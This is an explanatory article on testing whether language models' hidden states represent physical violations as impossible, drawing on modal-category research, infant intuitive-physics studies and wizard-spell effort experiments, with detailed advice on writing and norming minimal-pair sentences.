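# Testing Whether Language Models Represent Physical Violations as Impossible

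## What the test asks and where it came from

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict which word comes next. That text includes physics lessons and repair manuals, but also ghost stories, cartoon scripts and nonsense verse, in which people may walk through walls. Researchers want to know whether a model still learns the basic rules of the physical world. One way to find out is to give it sentences describing physical violations, which are events that break a physical principle, such as one solid object passing through another. Rather than relying on the model's written answers, the test examines the numbers the model computes while it processes such a sentence, to determine whether those numbers represent the violation as impossible or only as odd.

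The meaning of "impossible" here is easiest to see from one event in four versions.

| Version | Modal category | Definition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chilling a drink using ice | Probable | Possible and commonplace |
| Chilling a drink using snow | Improbable | Possible, but not commonplace |
| Chilling a drink using fire | Impossible | A law of nature rules it out, though a world with other laws might allow it |
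| Chilling a drink using yesterday | Inconceivable | A conceptual error leaves nothing to evaluate, in this world or any other |

Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) use these four versions in *Is This Just Fantasy?* to define modal categories, which classify events by whether they could happen. Philosophers use "modal" to describe talk about what could, must or cannot be so. Any two of the versions form a minimal pair, meaning that they differ only in the word that changes the category.

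### Rare, false and meaningless

A program trained to predict text learns a lot about how often people write things, which is a poor guide to what can happen. People rarely write about chilling a drink with snow, but they often write about ghosts that drift through walls. Lepori and colleagues also point out that the internet overrepresents unlikely events. A model that tracked only rarity would rate chilling a drink with snow close to chilling it with fire, and it might rate the ghost as more ordinary than either.

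People make serious mistakes when telling the impossible from the unfamiliar. *Denying the possible* (Goulding, Shtulman and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on how children judge possibility, gives two examples. Some people argued confidently that radio signals could never cross an ocean, mistaking something unfamiliar for something impossible. Many inventors made the opposite error when they tried to build perpetual motion machines.

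Most false sentences describe things that could have happened. *The Epistemology of Modality* (Mallozzi, Vaidya and Wallner, 2021), an encyclopedia entry on how people know what is possible, gives the example of Hillary Clinton, who lost the 2016 US presidential election but could have won it. "She won" is false, but her winning would not have broken any law of nature. Sentences about impossible events, read as reports about the real world, are all false too. If a model had an internal marker for falsehood and none for impossibility, the marker would still respond to the fire sentence, and an experimenter could easily mistake it for a marker of impossibility.

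"Yesterday" doesn't fit because the verb phrase "chill using" needs something a person can use. Linguists call such a requirement a selectional restriction. The verb "buy", for instance, needs an animate buyer, so "the laptop bought the teacher" breaks the restriction. Philosophers call such sentences category mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* observes that "The number two is blue" sounds wrong in a different way from "2 + 2 = 5", which is merely false, and from "The ran this", which is ungrammatical.

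Linguists and philosophers have long disputed whether category mistakes are literally meaningless. Noam Chomsky held in 1957 that they are grammatical but meaningless, and by 1965 had decided that they are ungrammatical. The philosopher W. V. Quine thought that people who call them meaningless are just recoiling from silly sentences. The test does not depend on who is right, because it requires only that a reader can picture what the fire sentence describes and say why it would fail, but cannot picture anything for the yesterday sentence.

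### Impossible under which laws?

Items for a physics test have to break a law of nature, because "cannot" has many other senses. People cannot fly from London to New York in under an hour because nobody has built a fast enough plane, and they cannot leave a room whose doors are locked. "The man lifted the piano with one hand" is a weak test item for the same reason, since whether he could do it depends on how strong he is.

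The test items also must not break the laws of logic. In the standard definitions that Mallozzi and colleagues give, a claim is physically possible if it is consistent with the laws of nature, and logically possible if it is consistent with the laws of logic. Everything physically possible is also logically possible, but the reverse does not hold. Walking through a brick wall is physically impossible but involves no contradiction. Drawing a circle that is also a square is logically impossible, and would remain so even if the laws of nature were different. PsyPost's *What are children's beliefs about what is possible?* describes experiments in which psychologists asked children aged four to seven about both events. The square circle does not fit neatly into any of the four modal categories. Like the inconceivable cases, it exists in no possible world, but it breaks no selectional restriction,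 because people draw both circles and squares. The simplest course is to leave such items out of a physics test.

The definition of "impossible" assumes that the laws of nature could have been different, because it allows that fire might chill drinks in a world with other laws. Many philosophers accept this assumption, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) sets out the case against it. Sydney Shoemaker and others argue that a property's causal powers are essential to it. On that view, someone who imagines massive bodies that don't follow the law of gravity is imagining bodies with some other property, which the entry calls "schmass". If they are right, no possible world contains fire that chills. Readers would still understand the fire sentence in a way that they do not understand the yesterday sentence, and the categories depend on that difference.

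A more practical difficulty is that some camping refrigerators burn gas to drive a cooling cycle, so in one sense people do chill drinks using fire. But an ordinary reader pictures somebody holding a glass over a fire, which will not cool it. The law that puts the fire sentence in the "impossible" row is therefore closer to an everyday expectation than to a theorem of thermodynamics.

### Why psychologists study impossibility

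Psychologists call a set of such everyday rules an intuitive theory. According to *Judgments of effort for magical violations of intuitive physics* (McCoy and Ullman, 2019), an intuitive theory organises some domain of life into concepts and rules for how they interact, much as a scientific theory does, and people use it to predict and explain what they see. Intuitive physics is the intuitive theory of how everyday objects behave. Some of its principles are innate or develop extremely early, including object permanence, the expectation that things continue to exist when nobody is looking at them.

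Intuitive physics can differ from real physics. *Tangled Physics*, a study of how people reason about knots, describes a well-known case. People make striking errors when they draw the path of a weight cut loose from a swinging pendulum, but they do much better when the pendulum is animated and they move a cup to catch the weight. Researchers still disagree about how accurate intuitive physics is.

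*The explanatory structure of unexplainable events* (Shtulman and Morgan, 2017) defines an impossible event, in psychological terms, as one that violates a property of the world that people take to be necessary. For example, someone who says that a stone cannot hang in mid-air holds a rule about support. With enough of these judgments, about enough kinds of events, researchers can begin to infer the rules people hold.

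Magic is convenient for this test because nobody has seen a real spell. McCoy and Ullman asked people to imagine wizards and judge how much effort different spells would take. Participants thought that conjuring a frog into existence would take more effort than levitating one a foot off the ground. Their rankings did not depend on how much fantasy they had read or watched, which suggests that they were drawing on beliefs about real objects rather than on the conventions of the genre. Genre conventions are harder to rule out as an explanation for a language model trained only on text, because its information about both fantasy and physics comes from text.

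Children aged four to six mostly deny that a person could keep a pet zebra or drink onion juice, according to Goulding and colleagues, although they agree with adults that nobody can walk through a brick wall. An experimenter who asked only about brick walls would have found no difference between these children and adults. Likewise, how a language model treats a physical violation means little until we also know how it treats events that are merely unusual.

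### Tokens, layers and directions

A chatbot can answer a question about brick walls, but its answer may depend as much on the wording of the question as on anything it has learned about walls. Researchers can instead give the model a sentence and examine the internal state that results. In Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026), Michael Lepori, who led the work on modal categories, compares this approach to neuroscience.

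A model first splits a sentence into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. "Someone chilled a drink using fire." becomes roughly eight tokens, the last of which is the full stop. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of computational stages called layers. Each layer revises every token's list, drawing on the lists of the tokens before it. A token's list after a given layer is called a hidden state. In the smallest version of GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, each hidden state holds 768 numbers, and larger models use thousands.

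Lepori and colleagues take the hidden state at the final full stop. The model has processed the whole sentence by then, so this hidden state can carry information about the whole event. The full stop is also the same token in every sentence, whereas the hidden states at "snow" and "fire" would differ simply because the words do.

A list of 768 numbers is also a point in a space of 768 dimensions, and in such a space one can draw an arrow from one region to another. That arrow is a direction, and it too is a list of 768 numbers. A modal difference vector is a direction of this kind: the average difference between the hidden states for sentences of two modal categories, for example improbable and impossible. To see how far a hidden state *h* lies along a direction *v*, one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results:

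*h · v = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + hₙvₙ*

The total is the projection. With two invented numbers per list in place of 768, suppose the direction from improbable to impossible is (3, −1). A fire sentence whose hidden state is (2, 1) has a projection of 6 − 1 = 5, and a snow sentence at (1, 4) has one of 3 − 4 = −1. The fire sentence lies further towards "impossible". (A geometer would also divide by the length of the arrow, but this rescales every sentence alike and leaves the order unchanged.)

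The model's ordinary output is a second source of evidence. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that actually occur gives the probability of the sentence:

*P(sentence) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × … × p(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁)*

Here *t₁* is the first token, and the bar means "given". Because these products become tiny, researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, −log *p*. With logarithms to base 2, surprisal is measured in bits. A token with a probability of 1 in 8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. The surprisal of a phrase is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens.

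Surprisal is easy to compute, but it combines everything that makes a word hard to predict into one number, including how common the word is and whether the style suits the passage. A longer sentence also tends to have a higher total because it has more tokens. High surprisal on "fire" therefore shows that the model gave the word a low probability, but not whether it did so because the event is impossible. Hidden states might separate these reasons, which is why the test uses them.

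### The 2025 proposal

*Is This Just Fantasy?* proposes the test in a few lines of its discussion section. Lepori and colleagues first released the paper in 2025 and published it at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. It suggests that because modal difference vectors capture distinctions such as the one between improbable and impossible, they could be used to examine directly the intuitive theories that a model derives from raw text. Researchers could write a controlled set of sentences covering different types of physics violation, then use the vectors to check whether a model represents each violation as impossible. The paper names two precedents for such a set, McCoy and Ullman's spells and a collection of test items on basic world knowledge that Anna Ivanova and colleagues released in 2024. Lepori and colleagues hope the results would help reveal which physical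 constraints the model has encoded.

The proposal is to score a model separately on each violation type, meaning the principle that an item breaks. Lepori and colleagues computed their vectors from sentences that include physically impossible events, such as baking a cake inside a freezer, but they treat these events as a single class. A model could do well on that class as a whole and still not represent object permanence at all, for example. Separate scores would reveal such a gap. The proposal doesn't list the violation types or set a threshold for deciding that a model represents one of them as impossible. Each part of the procedure has had some use, but no published study appears to have run the whole procedure.

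To run the test, the experimenter chooses the violation types, writes minimal pairs for each that match an impossible event with an unusual but possible one, and asks people to judge the sentences. The experimenter then uses a separate set of sentences to compute the direction from improbable to impossible in the model's hidden states. Next, the experimenter runs the minimal pairs through the model, records each sentence's surprisal, and projects the hidden state at its full stop onto that direction. The score for each violation type is the share of pairs in which the impossible sentence lies further along the direction than the possible one. Finally, the experimenter checks whether rarity, falsehood or oddness could have produced the same scores.

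## Which physical violations to include

To score a model on each type of violation, an experimenter needs a list of types. Most come from psychologists who have spent decades distinguishing infants' different expectations about objects. Video tests for AI systems, such as *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), use several principles from this research. The remaining types come from school physics.

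| Violation type | Principle | A sentence that breaks it | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permanence | Objects do not start or stop existing by themselves | The brick in the locked safe ceased to exist. | Infant research |
| Cohesion | A solid object stays in one piece unless something breaks it | The steel bar came apart when the feather touched it. | Infant research |
| Continuity | An object moves along a connected path | The ball got from one box to the other without crossing the space between them. | Infant research |
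| Solidity | Two solid objects cannot be in the same place at once | The marble passed through the unbroken window. | Infant research |
| Support and gravity | Objects fall when nothing holds them up | The brick stayed in mid-air after the builder let go of it. | Infant research |
| Inertia | A freely moving object does not suddenly change speed or direction | The puck turned back halfway across the ice without hitting anything. | Infant research |
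| Constancy of shape and colour | Objects keep their shape and colour unless something changes them | The wooden cube became a ball while it lay in the drawer. | Infant research |
| Material behaviour | Each material behaves in its own way; liquids, for example, flow | The milk stood upright on the table after the glass around it broke. | Infant research for liquids, school physics for other materials |
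| Heat flow | Heat passes from hotter things to colder ones unless something drives it the other way | The cup of tea grew hotter as it stood in the snow. | School physics |
| Conservation | The total amount of matter, or of energy, stays the same | One litre of water filled three one-litre bottles at the same time. | School physics |

In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) collected short standard definitions of most of the infant principles to test AI models that predict video. They list gravity and support separately, mainly because researchers test support by pushing an object off a platform and gravity by dropping it in the air. This difference hardly matters in a written sentence, so one type can cover both. According to *Rooks perceive support relations similar to six-month-old babies*,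 an object is supported only if it has the right kind of contact with its platform, and enough of it.

### How infants sort the principles

Infants can't answer questions, so psychologists time how long they look. Baillargeon's *Infants' Physical World* describes the usual method. Infants watch one event that fits an expectation and another that breaks it. If they reliably look longer at the second, with suitable controls, researchers conclude that they had the expectation. At two and a half months, infants look longer when a toy mouse goes behind one screen and comes out from behind another without crossing the gap between them.

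Other expectations appear later. Spelke, Breinlinger and colleagues (1992) found in *Origins of knowledge* that young infants reason in line with continuity and solidity but not with gravity or inertia. In *Early knowledge of object motion*, Spelke, Katz and colleagues (1994) found that infants of four and six months did not seem to expect a hidden ball to keep moving smoothly. At eight and ten months, this expectation was still weaker than the one about continuity. In their review *Physics for infants*, Hespos and vanMarle (2012) report that infants use shape to tell objects apart at four and a half months, but colour only at eleven and a half. By five months, infants also expect a solid pipe to sink into a liquid.

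Some of the experiments fit two types of violation. When a ball rolls behind a screen and turns up on the far side of a solid wall, it may have passed through the wall, which breaks solidity, or it may have stopped existing and started again, which breaks continuity. Hespos and vanMarle say one could argue for either. Written items can avoid this ambiguity by stating that the ball passed through the wall.

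Cohesion is harder to write about. Hespos and vanMarle describe an experiment in which ten-month-olds lost track of how much cracker there was after someone broke it in two. Breaking a cracker disrupts infants' tracking of objects but is physically possible, so a cohesion item has to rule out ordinary breakage. This is why the example above uses a steel bar and a feather.

Baillargeon's work also suggests how to vary the items within each type of violation. At four and a half months, infants notice something wrong when a tall object disappears behind a short container. Not until about seven and a half months do they notice when it disappears inside the container, and not until about twelve months when it disappears under a short cover. They learn about each kind of event separately. A language model might too, and could handle walls well but lids poorly. If every solidity item involved a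 wall, the solidity score would measure only how well the model handles walls.

People learn about heat flow and conservation in school physics, although infants have some relevant expectations about number. The heat-flow items have to exclude machines, because a refrigerator uses energy to move heat from cold to hot.

### Ten spells, ranked by effort

People judge some of these violations to be harder than others. In the first of McCoy and Ullman's three studies of wizards' spells, 201 people recruited online each ranked ten spells by effort. All ten spells acted on a frog, so differences in ranking could not come from differences between targets. Conjuring the frog into existence ranked hardest overall, with 53% of participants rating it the hardest of the ten, and turning it purple ranked easiest.

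For the second study, McCoy and Ullman recruited 370 new people and asked them how many magic points each spell would take, instead of asking them to rank the spells. To put everyone on the same scale, they told participants that turning a frog purple took ten points. One group saw the original spells. The other saw enlarged versions, with a cow in place of the frog or with any number in the spell multiplied by 100, so that levitating a frog one foot became levitating it 100 feet. Participants gave the enlarged spells more points, even though nobody saw both versions. Both groups gave conjuring about four times as many points as levitation. The third study repeated the second with 600 recruits and a preregistered analysis plan, and gave the same results. After McCoy and Ullman removed people who failed attention checks or lived outside the United States, the three studies had 195, 340 and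 479 participants.

To compare the orders, McCoy and Ullman used Spearman's rank correlation. When there are no ties, its formula is

*ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))*

where *n* is the number of items and *d* is the difference between an item's ranks in the two orders. Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1. With ten spells, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation only to 0.99. Between studies, and between the groups within them, the correlations of median ranks were all 0.91 or higher. When McCoy and Ullman ordered the spells by median points instead, one comparison fell to 0.89. Individuals agreed less well with the typical order: their average correlation with it was 0.54 in the first study and between 0.64 and 0.69 in the others. The stable order therefore belongs to the group, and a model should be compared with the group's order.

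McCoy and Ullman checked whether the order depended on exposure to fantasy by splitting participants at the median exposure and comparing the two halves. When exposure to books, films and games was combined, the two halves' orders correlated at 0.90 or above in every study.

McCoy and Ullman explain the order by what each spell changes and the age at which infants start to expect that thing to stay the same.

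| Spells | Effort | What changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conjure a frog; make a frog cease to exist | Highest | Whether the object exists at all |
| Turn a frog into a mouse; split it into two smaller frogs | High | What kind of thing it is, or how many there are |
| Turn a frog invisible, turn it to stone or double its size | Middle | Its visibility, material or size |
| Teleport a frog one foot, levitate it one foot or turn it purple | Lowest | Where it is, or its colour |

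The hardest spells violate the expectations that infants form first, which are about permanence and cohesion. Infants also form expectations about kind and number early, though later than those about permanence. McCoy and Ullman say that psychologists know less about when infants form expectations about invisibility, size and material. They call location and colour accidental properties, which an object can lose and still be the same object.

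The account fits levitation and colour well, since infants are slow to expect objects to fall and slow to use colour, but it fits teleportation badly. A frog that jumps a foot forward without crossing the space between breaks continuity, which infants expect within their first three months, yet adults rate the spell among the easiest. Perhaps adults judge a spell more by its result, a frog a foot away, than by how the frog got there. McCoy and Ullman also drew the link with age after seeing the rankings, which covered only ten spells, so it is better treated as a hypothesis than as a finding.

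It still gives a more detailed prediction for language models than a yes or no for each type. If a model has learned a similar intuitive physics from text, a report of a frog coming into existence should lie further along the direction from improbable to impossible than a report of a frog turning purple. A report of a frog becoming a mouse should fall between them. An experimenter can test this by ranking the ten projections and correlating them with the human order, using the formula above.

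Some evidence suggests that projections vary by degree. Lepori and colleagues used a model's projections to predict what percentage of adults would call an event possible. The predictions for staying awake for five hours, five days and five years were 94%, 67% and 25%, while the adults' actual figures were 100%, 53% and 5%. But these events range from possible to impossible, whereas the events in McCoy and Ullman's order are mostly impossible. A model could represent every spell as impossible without ordering them as people do, so the correlation should accompany the score for each type, not replace it.

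Anyone can paint an object purple, so turning purple is also a doubtful violation, and a low projection for it might be correct. None of the ten spells tests solidity, inertia or heat flow, so the experimenter would first have to collect a human ranking for those types of violation.

### Degrees of impossibility within one type

Besides differences between types, people also find some violations of a single principle worse than others. Shtulman and Morgan wrote 18 pairs of spells, six of them about physics, and presented them as part of the curriculum at Harry Potter's school. Both spells in a pair broke the same principle but differed in something that should not matter once that principle no longer holds. For example, making a basketball float and making a bowling ball float both break the rule that unsupported objects fall. If magic has removed the need for support, weight should make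 no difference.

When undergraduates had to choose the harder of two spells, they picked the one Shtulman and Morgan expected in 85% of judgments about physical pairs, where guessing would give 50%. When other students could also answer "equally difficult", the figure was 57%, against 33% for guessing. Another group explained their choices, citing the expected reason, such as weight, for 96% of the expected choices and 19% of the others. Students who invented their own levitation spells made them harder by making the objects heavier. Preschoolers sorted the physical spells as expected 62% of the time.

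The effect did not appear for every pair. When students could call the two equally hard, they did not reliably judge turning coal into gold to be harder than turning it into silver. The effect depends on particular beliefs about causes, and people may have no belief about why gold should be harder.

Shtulman and Morgan explain this by proposing that causal beliefs form a network. Magic that cuts the link between contact and support leaves the link between weight and support in place, so a heavy object still seems harder to hold up. They say the proposal needs direct testing. It matters for comparing violation types in a language model because if the permanence items were about pianos and the solidity items about marbles, a higher score for permanence might reflect the size of pianos. Using the same few objects across all types, as McCoy and Ullman did with their frog, removes this problem.

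Experimenters could also test degree within a type by asking whether the floating bowling ball lies further along the direction than the floating basketball. The human evidence for differences of this kind is mixed. Gong and Shtulman (2021), in *The Plausible Impossible*, repeated the experiments with 466 Chinese adults and mostly found the same pattern, except when each person rated only one spell from each pair. Americans in that condition had rated the more extreme physical spells as harder, at 4.1 against 3.4 on a seven-point scale. Chinese participants rated them as slightly easier, at 2.8 against 3.2, but that difference could have been due to chance. A model that processes one sentence at a time is much like those participants because it has no second spell for comparison. The difference between types is therefore a safer prediction than the difference between the two balls.

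### Removing the magic from the wording

Spells make good questions for people and poor sentences for a language model. Words such as "conjure", "levitate" and "teleport" occur largely in fantasy and science fiction, and so do wizards. If a model's hidden states differed between "The wizard levitated a frog" and "The boy lifted a frog", the difference might come from the genre. The remedy is to report the same event in the words one would use for an ordinary one:

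- "Conjure a frog into existence" becomes "A frog came into existence inside the sealed, empty jar."
- "Levitate a frog 1 foot off the ground" becomes "The frog stayed a foot above the ground with nothing holding it up."

The last few words of the second rewrite are necessary because a frog can float in mid-air without violating physics. In 1997 the physicist Andre Geim and his colleagues floated a live frog inside a powerful magnet, where the magnetic force held it up. Spell wording makes such exceptions easy to miss, because "levitate" doesn't specify what holds the object up.

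Surrounding text can also make an impossible event seem like part of a fantasy story. *Children and adults can suspend core principles about objects and agents* reports that after seeing a little counterevidence on a screen, adults and children aged four to six set aside solidity, continuity and the rule that objects interact only by contact. A model that has just processed nine impossible events may likewise treat the tenth as normal for the story. Presenting each sentence alone avoids this.

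### Where physics and intuition disagree

A marble passing through a window without breaking the glass violates a law of physics, and people also judge it impossible. If a model's hidden states distinguish a sentence about this event from sentences about possible events, they may reflect the physical law or what people would say about the event. Researchers can tell which only by using sentences about events whose possibility people misjudge.

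Shtulman and Young (2024), in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, built such a contrast for people. Students judged statements about matter as quickly as they could, including "bricks occupy space", which is true and seems true, "air occupies space", which is true but seems false, and "rainbows occupy space", which is false but seems true. People are generally slower and less accurate when science and intuition conflict. Scientific pictures and a lesson on the subject each made the students more accurate but not faster, and neither removed the conflict. Shtulman and Young conclude that people can learn to favour the scientific answer without losing the intuitive one. Much of the text that models learn from comes from people who have both answers, so a model could plausibly pick up both.

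These statements would not work directly in a test of physical violations. They describe properties instead of events, and the fourth kind, "numbers occupy space", is a category mistake, which would count as inconceivable. But the same two-by-two design works with events.

| | People accept it | People reject it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Physics allows it** | The brick fell to the ground after the builder let go of it. | The weighted wire sank through the block of ice and left the block in one piece. |
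| **Physics forbids it** | Each falling weight turned the wheel, which lifted the next weight and ground the miller's corn all year. | The brick stayed in mid-air after the builder let go of it. |

The wire is a classroom demonstration in which ice melts under the pressure of the wire and the water freezes again above it. The wheel is a perpetual motion machine. It would have to produce energy from nothing to grind any corn, but the description sounds like ordinary machinery. The item must not contain the phrase "perpetual motion", because textbooks often call perpetual motion impossible and a model could react to the phrase alone.

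Suppose an experimenter averages the projections in each cell of the design. Let *a* be the average for events that physics allows and people accept, *b* for those that physics allows and people reject, *c* for those that physics forbids and people accept, and *d* for those that physics forbids and people reject. Two differences then describe the model:

*effect of physics = (c + d)/2 − (a + b)/2*

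*effect of people's judgments = (b + d)/2 − (a + c)/2*

Subtracting the effect of people's judgments from the effect of physics leaves *c − b*. The brick sentences cancel out, so only the wire and wheel sentences can show which of the two the model follows more closely. With invented averages of *a* = 0, *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and *d* = 4, the effect of physics is 1 and the effect of people's judgments is 3, so this model would mostly agree with people. An experimenter who tested only the brick sentences would find a difference of 4 and might credit the model with knowing about gravity.

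Whether agreement with people counts as failure depends on the research question. A model that shared people's mistakes about motion would have a very human intuitive theory of physics, but it would be a poor guide to engineering. Either way, the experimenter has to ask people which sentences they accept. For example, someone who remembers the demonstration in which a wire passes through a block of ice will not reject a sentence describing it.

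For some types of violation, few sentences fit the cell for events that physics forbids but people accept. Spelke, Katz and colleagues reviewed published studies in which people drew the paths of moving objects, and found no drawing in which an object skipped part of its path or passed through another object. Mistakes about inertia were common. Some adults think that an object dropped from a moving carrier falls straight down, and some think that a ball leaving a curved tube keeps curving, though they expect water from the same tube to go straight. "The ball left the curved tube and kept curving across the table" is therefore a good candidate for that cell, and the same sentence about water would show whether a model also treats the two differently.

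## Writing and checking the sentences

For each violation type, an experimenter needs sentences in which the physics goes wrong and as little else as possible does. This pair tests solidity:

- Without leaving a mark, the marble passed through the doughnut.
- Without leaving a mark, the marble passed through the windowpane.

The first event is odd but possible, because a ring doughnut has a hole, while the second is impossible. The experimenter wants any difference in a model's hidden states between the two to come from solidity, so most of the work of writing items is removing other possible causes.

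### One frame, one changed word

The two sentences differ only in the last word. The shared part is the frame, and the place where they differ is the slot. Because the frame is the same, a difference in the model's response can't be due to the marble, the verb, or the style. The windowpane sentence needs "without leaving a mark" because a reader might otherwise think the marble smashed the pane. The doughnut sentence doesn't need the phrase but includes it so that the pair differs by one word instead of five.

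The slot comes last because most language models process text from left to right. The model computes identical hidden states for both sentences up to the final "the", so any later difference comes from "doughnut" or "windowpane" in that context. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Shades of Zero*, wrote 70 items this way, including the one about chilling a drink. Each item starts with an everyday action and the start of a phrase about how it is done, such as "baking a cake inside". It has four endings: "an oven" (probable), "an airfryer" (improbable), "a freezer" (impossible) and "a sigh" (inconceivable).

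Hu and colleagues put a full stop after each ending before giving it to the language models, because later words can make a nonsensical event plausible. "Washing your hair with applause" makes no sense, but "washing your hair with applause playing on a speaker in the bathroom" describes an ordinary shower. The full stop rules out such continuations. The experimenter also reads the hidden state at that token.

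The possible sentence in each pair should be improbable, so that rarity alone cannot distinguish it from the impossible one. "The marble passed through the hoop" is easier to write but too ordinary. Finding an improbable partner for every impossible sentence takes ingenuity, and for some violation types it is the hardest step.

### Differences that have nothing to do with physics

Even when only one word changes, the two words may differ in other ways, most obviously in how common they are. "An airfryer" occurs less often in text than "an oven", so a model may assign it a lower probability for that reason alone. To check for such differences, Hu and colleagues counted how often each ending occurs in a 2.6-trillion-token collection of text. The inconceivable endings, which include ordinary words such as "yesterday", were more common than the others. Anyone writing new pairs can count first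 and then choose words of similar frequency.

A rare word also often takes several tokens where a common one takes one, which raises its total surprisal. Hu and colleagues therefore averaged surprisal over the tokens in each ending. Averaging does not help with hidden states, because a longer word also moves the full stop to a later position. It is safer to choose words with the same number of tokens and to check this separately for each model, since models split words differently.

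A word can also fit the topic of a sentence without fitting the event it describes. In one of the 70 items, the improbable way to smash a pumpkin is with a boulder and the impossible way is with a leaf. Leaves are more closely related to pumpkins than boulders are, so a model that responded to topic might assign "leaf" a higher probability. Research by James Michaelov and colleagues suggests that this relatedness can seriously distort sentence probabilities. Experimenters can ask people to rate how closely each candidate word relates to the frame, and keep pairs with similar ratings.

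Animacy, the difference between living things and objects, affects which events a reader expects. For example, a frog can leap off a table by itself, unlike a brick. If the impossible sentence is about a brick and its partner is about a frog, the model might be responding to the difference in animacy. The two words in the slot should therefore both name living things or both name objects.

Broken selectional restrictions are harder to spot. Hu and colleagues adapt an example from research on reading:

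- The hamster lifted the refrigerator.
- The hamster entertained the refrigerator.

Neither event can happen. In the first sentence the trouble lies in the world, because hamsters are weak. In the second it lies in the verb, because only something with a mind can be entertained. One way to tell the cases apart is to change the subject. A crane can lift a refrigerator, but no subject at all can entertain one. (With enough pulleys a hamster could lift it too, so the first sentence would still make a poor physics item.)

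Some of the 70 items are doubtful by this standard. "Washing your hair with a rainbow" is among the impossible events, but Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it may break a restriction on the verb "wash", which seems to need a liquid. If many impossible sentences had this fault, a model could use its knowledge of verbs to tell them from the possible ones.

Fiction can make an impossible event predictable. Hu and colleagues point out that a model may well expect "dragon" after "The wizard plucked a scale from his fire-breathing". A frame about an everyday action makes fantasy less likely, and using the same frame in both sentences gives them the same style up to the slot. The word in the slot must not suggest fantasy either, as "vanished" would.

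A literal reading is difficult to enforce in any style. Hu and colleagues told their participants to take each sentence literally, but note that there is no obvious way to impose this on a model when measuring its probabilities. Someone might say that a tiramisu "bakes" in the refrigerator, meaning that it sets there. Verbs with a narrow physical meaning leave less room for nonliteral readings, so "rose" and "sank" are safer than "baked", provided the subject is a physical object such as a ball. A share price can also rise or sink.

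### Crossing a steel ball with a cork

Matching words on frequency, length, topic and animacy takes a lot of effort, and two words will always differ in some respect that nobody thought to match. Another solution is to use every word in both possible and impossible sentences. Suppose each sentence begins "Released underwater in the still pool," and continues in one of four ways:

| | …rose to the surface. | …sank to the bottom. |
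| --- | --- | --- |
| **the solid steel ball…** | Impossible | Possible |
| **the dry cork…** | Possible | Impossible |

The words "steel", "cork", "rose" and "sank" each appear once in a possible sentence and once in an impossible one. A model that reacted strongly to steel, or to things rising, would therefore react equally in both kinds of sentence. Only the combination of object and outcome makes a sentence impossible. The adjectives are needed because a hollow steel ball can float, a waterlogged cork can sink, and moving water can carry either one.

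To see why this works, suppose that the projection of each sentence is the sum of a baseline *m*, an effect *a* of the object, an effect *b* of the outcome, and an extra amount *v* if the event is impossible:

*steel rises = m + a(steel) + b(rises) + v*

*cork sinks = m + a(cork) + b(sinks) + v*

*steel sinks = m + a(steel) + b(sinks)*

*cork rises = m + a(cork) + b(rises)*

Take the average of the two impossible sentences and subtract the average of the two possible ones. Every term cancels except *v*:

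*(steel rises + cork sinks)/2 − (steel sinks + cork rises)/2 = v*

In an invented example, the baseline is 0, steel adds 2, rising adds 1, impossibility adds 3, and cork and sinking add nothing. The steel ball then scores 6 when it rises and 2 when it sinks, and the cork scores 3 when it sinks and 1 when it rises. Testing only the steel ball would give a difference of 4, and testing only the cork would give 2. With all four sentences, the impossible ones average 4.5 and the possible ones 1.5, so the difference is 3, the amount impossibility adds.

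The calculation assumes that each word adds the same amount wherever it appears, which may not be true of real models, partly because some words often occur together. People probably write about corks rising in water far more often than about corks sinking, so "the cork sank" is an unusual pairing as well as an impossible event. Crossing does not remove this problem, because it isolates the effect of pairing the words, and that effect includes how rarely they occur together.

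This is why a crossed item still needs improbable partners. Pumice is a volcanic rock so full of gas bubbles that it often floats, and ebony is a wood so dense that it usually sinks. "The dry pumice stone rose to the surface" can be paired with the steel ball sentence, and "the block of ebony sank to the bottom" with the cork sentence. Both events are possible, though people seldom write about stones rising or wood sinking. The two sentences in each pair describe the outcome with the same phrase, so the experimenter can also compare that phrase's surprisal without worrying about how common its words are.

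Some people do not know that pumice floats and would call the pumice sentence impossible. An experimenter who wanted physics and intuition to agree would have to drop the sentence or describe the stone differently. "The stone full of air bubbles" gives readers a hint but adds four words.

Hu and colleagues could not cross their inconceivable endings because no frame about using an object makes "yesterday" a sensible ending. The physics test depends mainly on the contrast between improbable and impossible events, where crossing usually works. The experimenter needs inconceivable sentences only to check that the model is not responding to nonsense, and must use matching for those instead.

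### What people make of the sentences

Norming, the collection of human judgments about the sentences, shows whether readers see the intended difference. In their first experiment, Hu and colleagues recruited 149 native English speakers in the United States. Each person saw all 70 frames, each with one of its four endings, and labelled each event probable, improbable, impossible or nonsense. The researchers used "nonsense" to avoid the technical word "inconceivable". Before starting, participants read definitions with examples and had to label eight practice items correctly.

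In a second experiment, 50 other people rated how likely someone was to do each thing by moving a slider from "extremely unlikely" to "extremely likely". The researchers recorded the slider's position as a number from 0 to 100.

| Intended category | Trials with the intended label | Commonest other labels | Average likelihood rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probable | 96% | (4% in total) | 92.2 |
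| Improbable | 55% | Probable 36%, impossible 7% | 45.6 |
| Impossible | 63% | Nonsense 24%, improbable 12% | 5.0 |
| Inconceivable | 83% | Impossible 16% | 4.2 |

Guessing would produce the intended label 25% of the time, so people clearly recognised all four categories. Hu and colleagues reasonably treat this as support for their items as a set, but it is much weaker support for any single item. More than a third of the judgments about impossible events disagreed with the label, so a test that used all 70 impossible sentences unchanged would include some that many readers do not consider impossible.

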